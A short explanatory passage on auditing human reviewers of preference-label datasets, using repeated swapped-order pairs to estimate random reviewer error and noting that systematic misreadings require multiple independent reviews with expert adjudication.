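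An auditor can test reviewers for inconsistency by showing them some pairs twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If a reviewer makes random mistakes at a rate r, the two verdicts will conflict on 2r(1 − r) of the repeated pairs. If 10% of the repeated pairs conflict, the reviewer's error rate is about 5.3%. At that rate, a dataset with 5.4% label noise would appear to have 10.1%.

Repeated pairs can't reveal a reviewer who consistently misunderstands the instructions. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" could give the same answers each time and still flag many correct labels. Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one label per item is generally not enough to separate their errors from errors in the data. The auditor then needs several independent reviews of at least some pairs, with an expert to settle disagreements, and has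 to include that work in the cost of each reference label.
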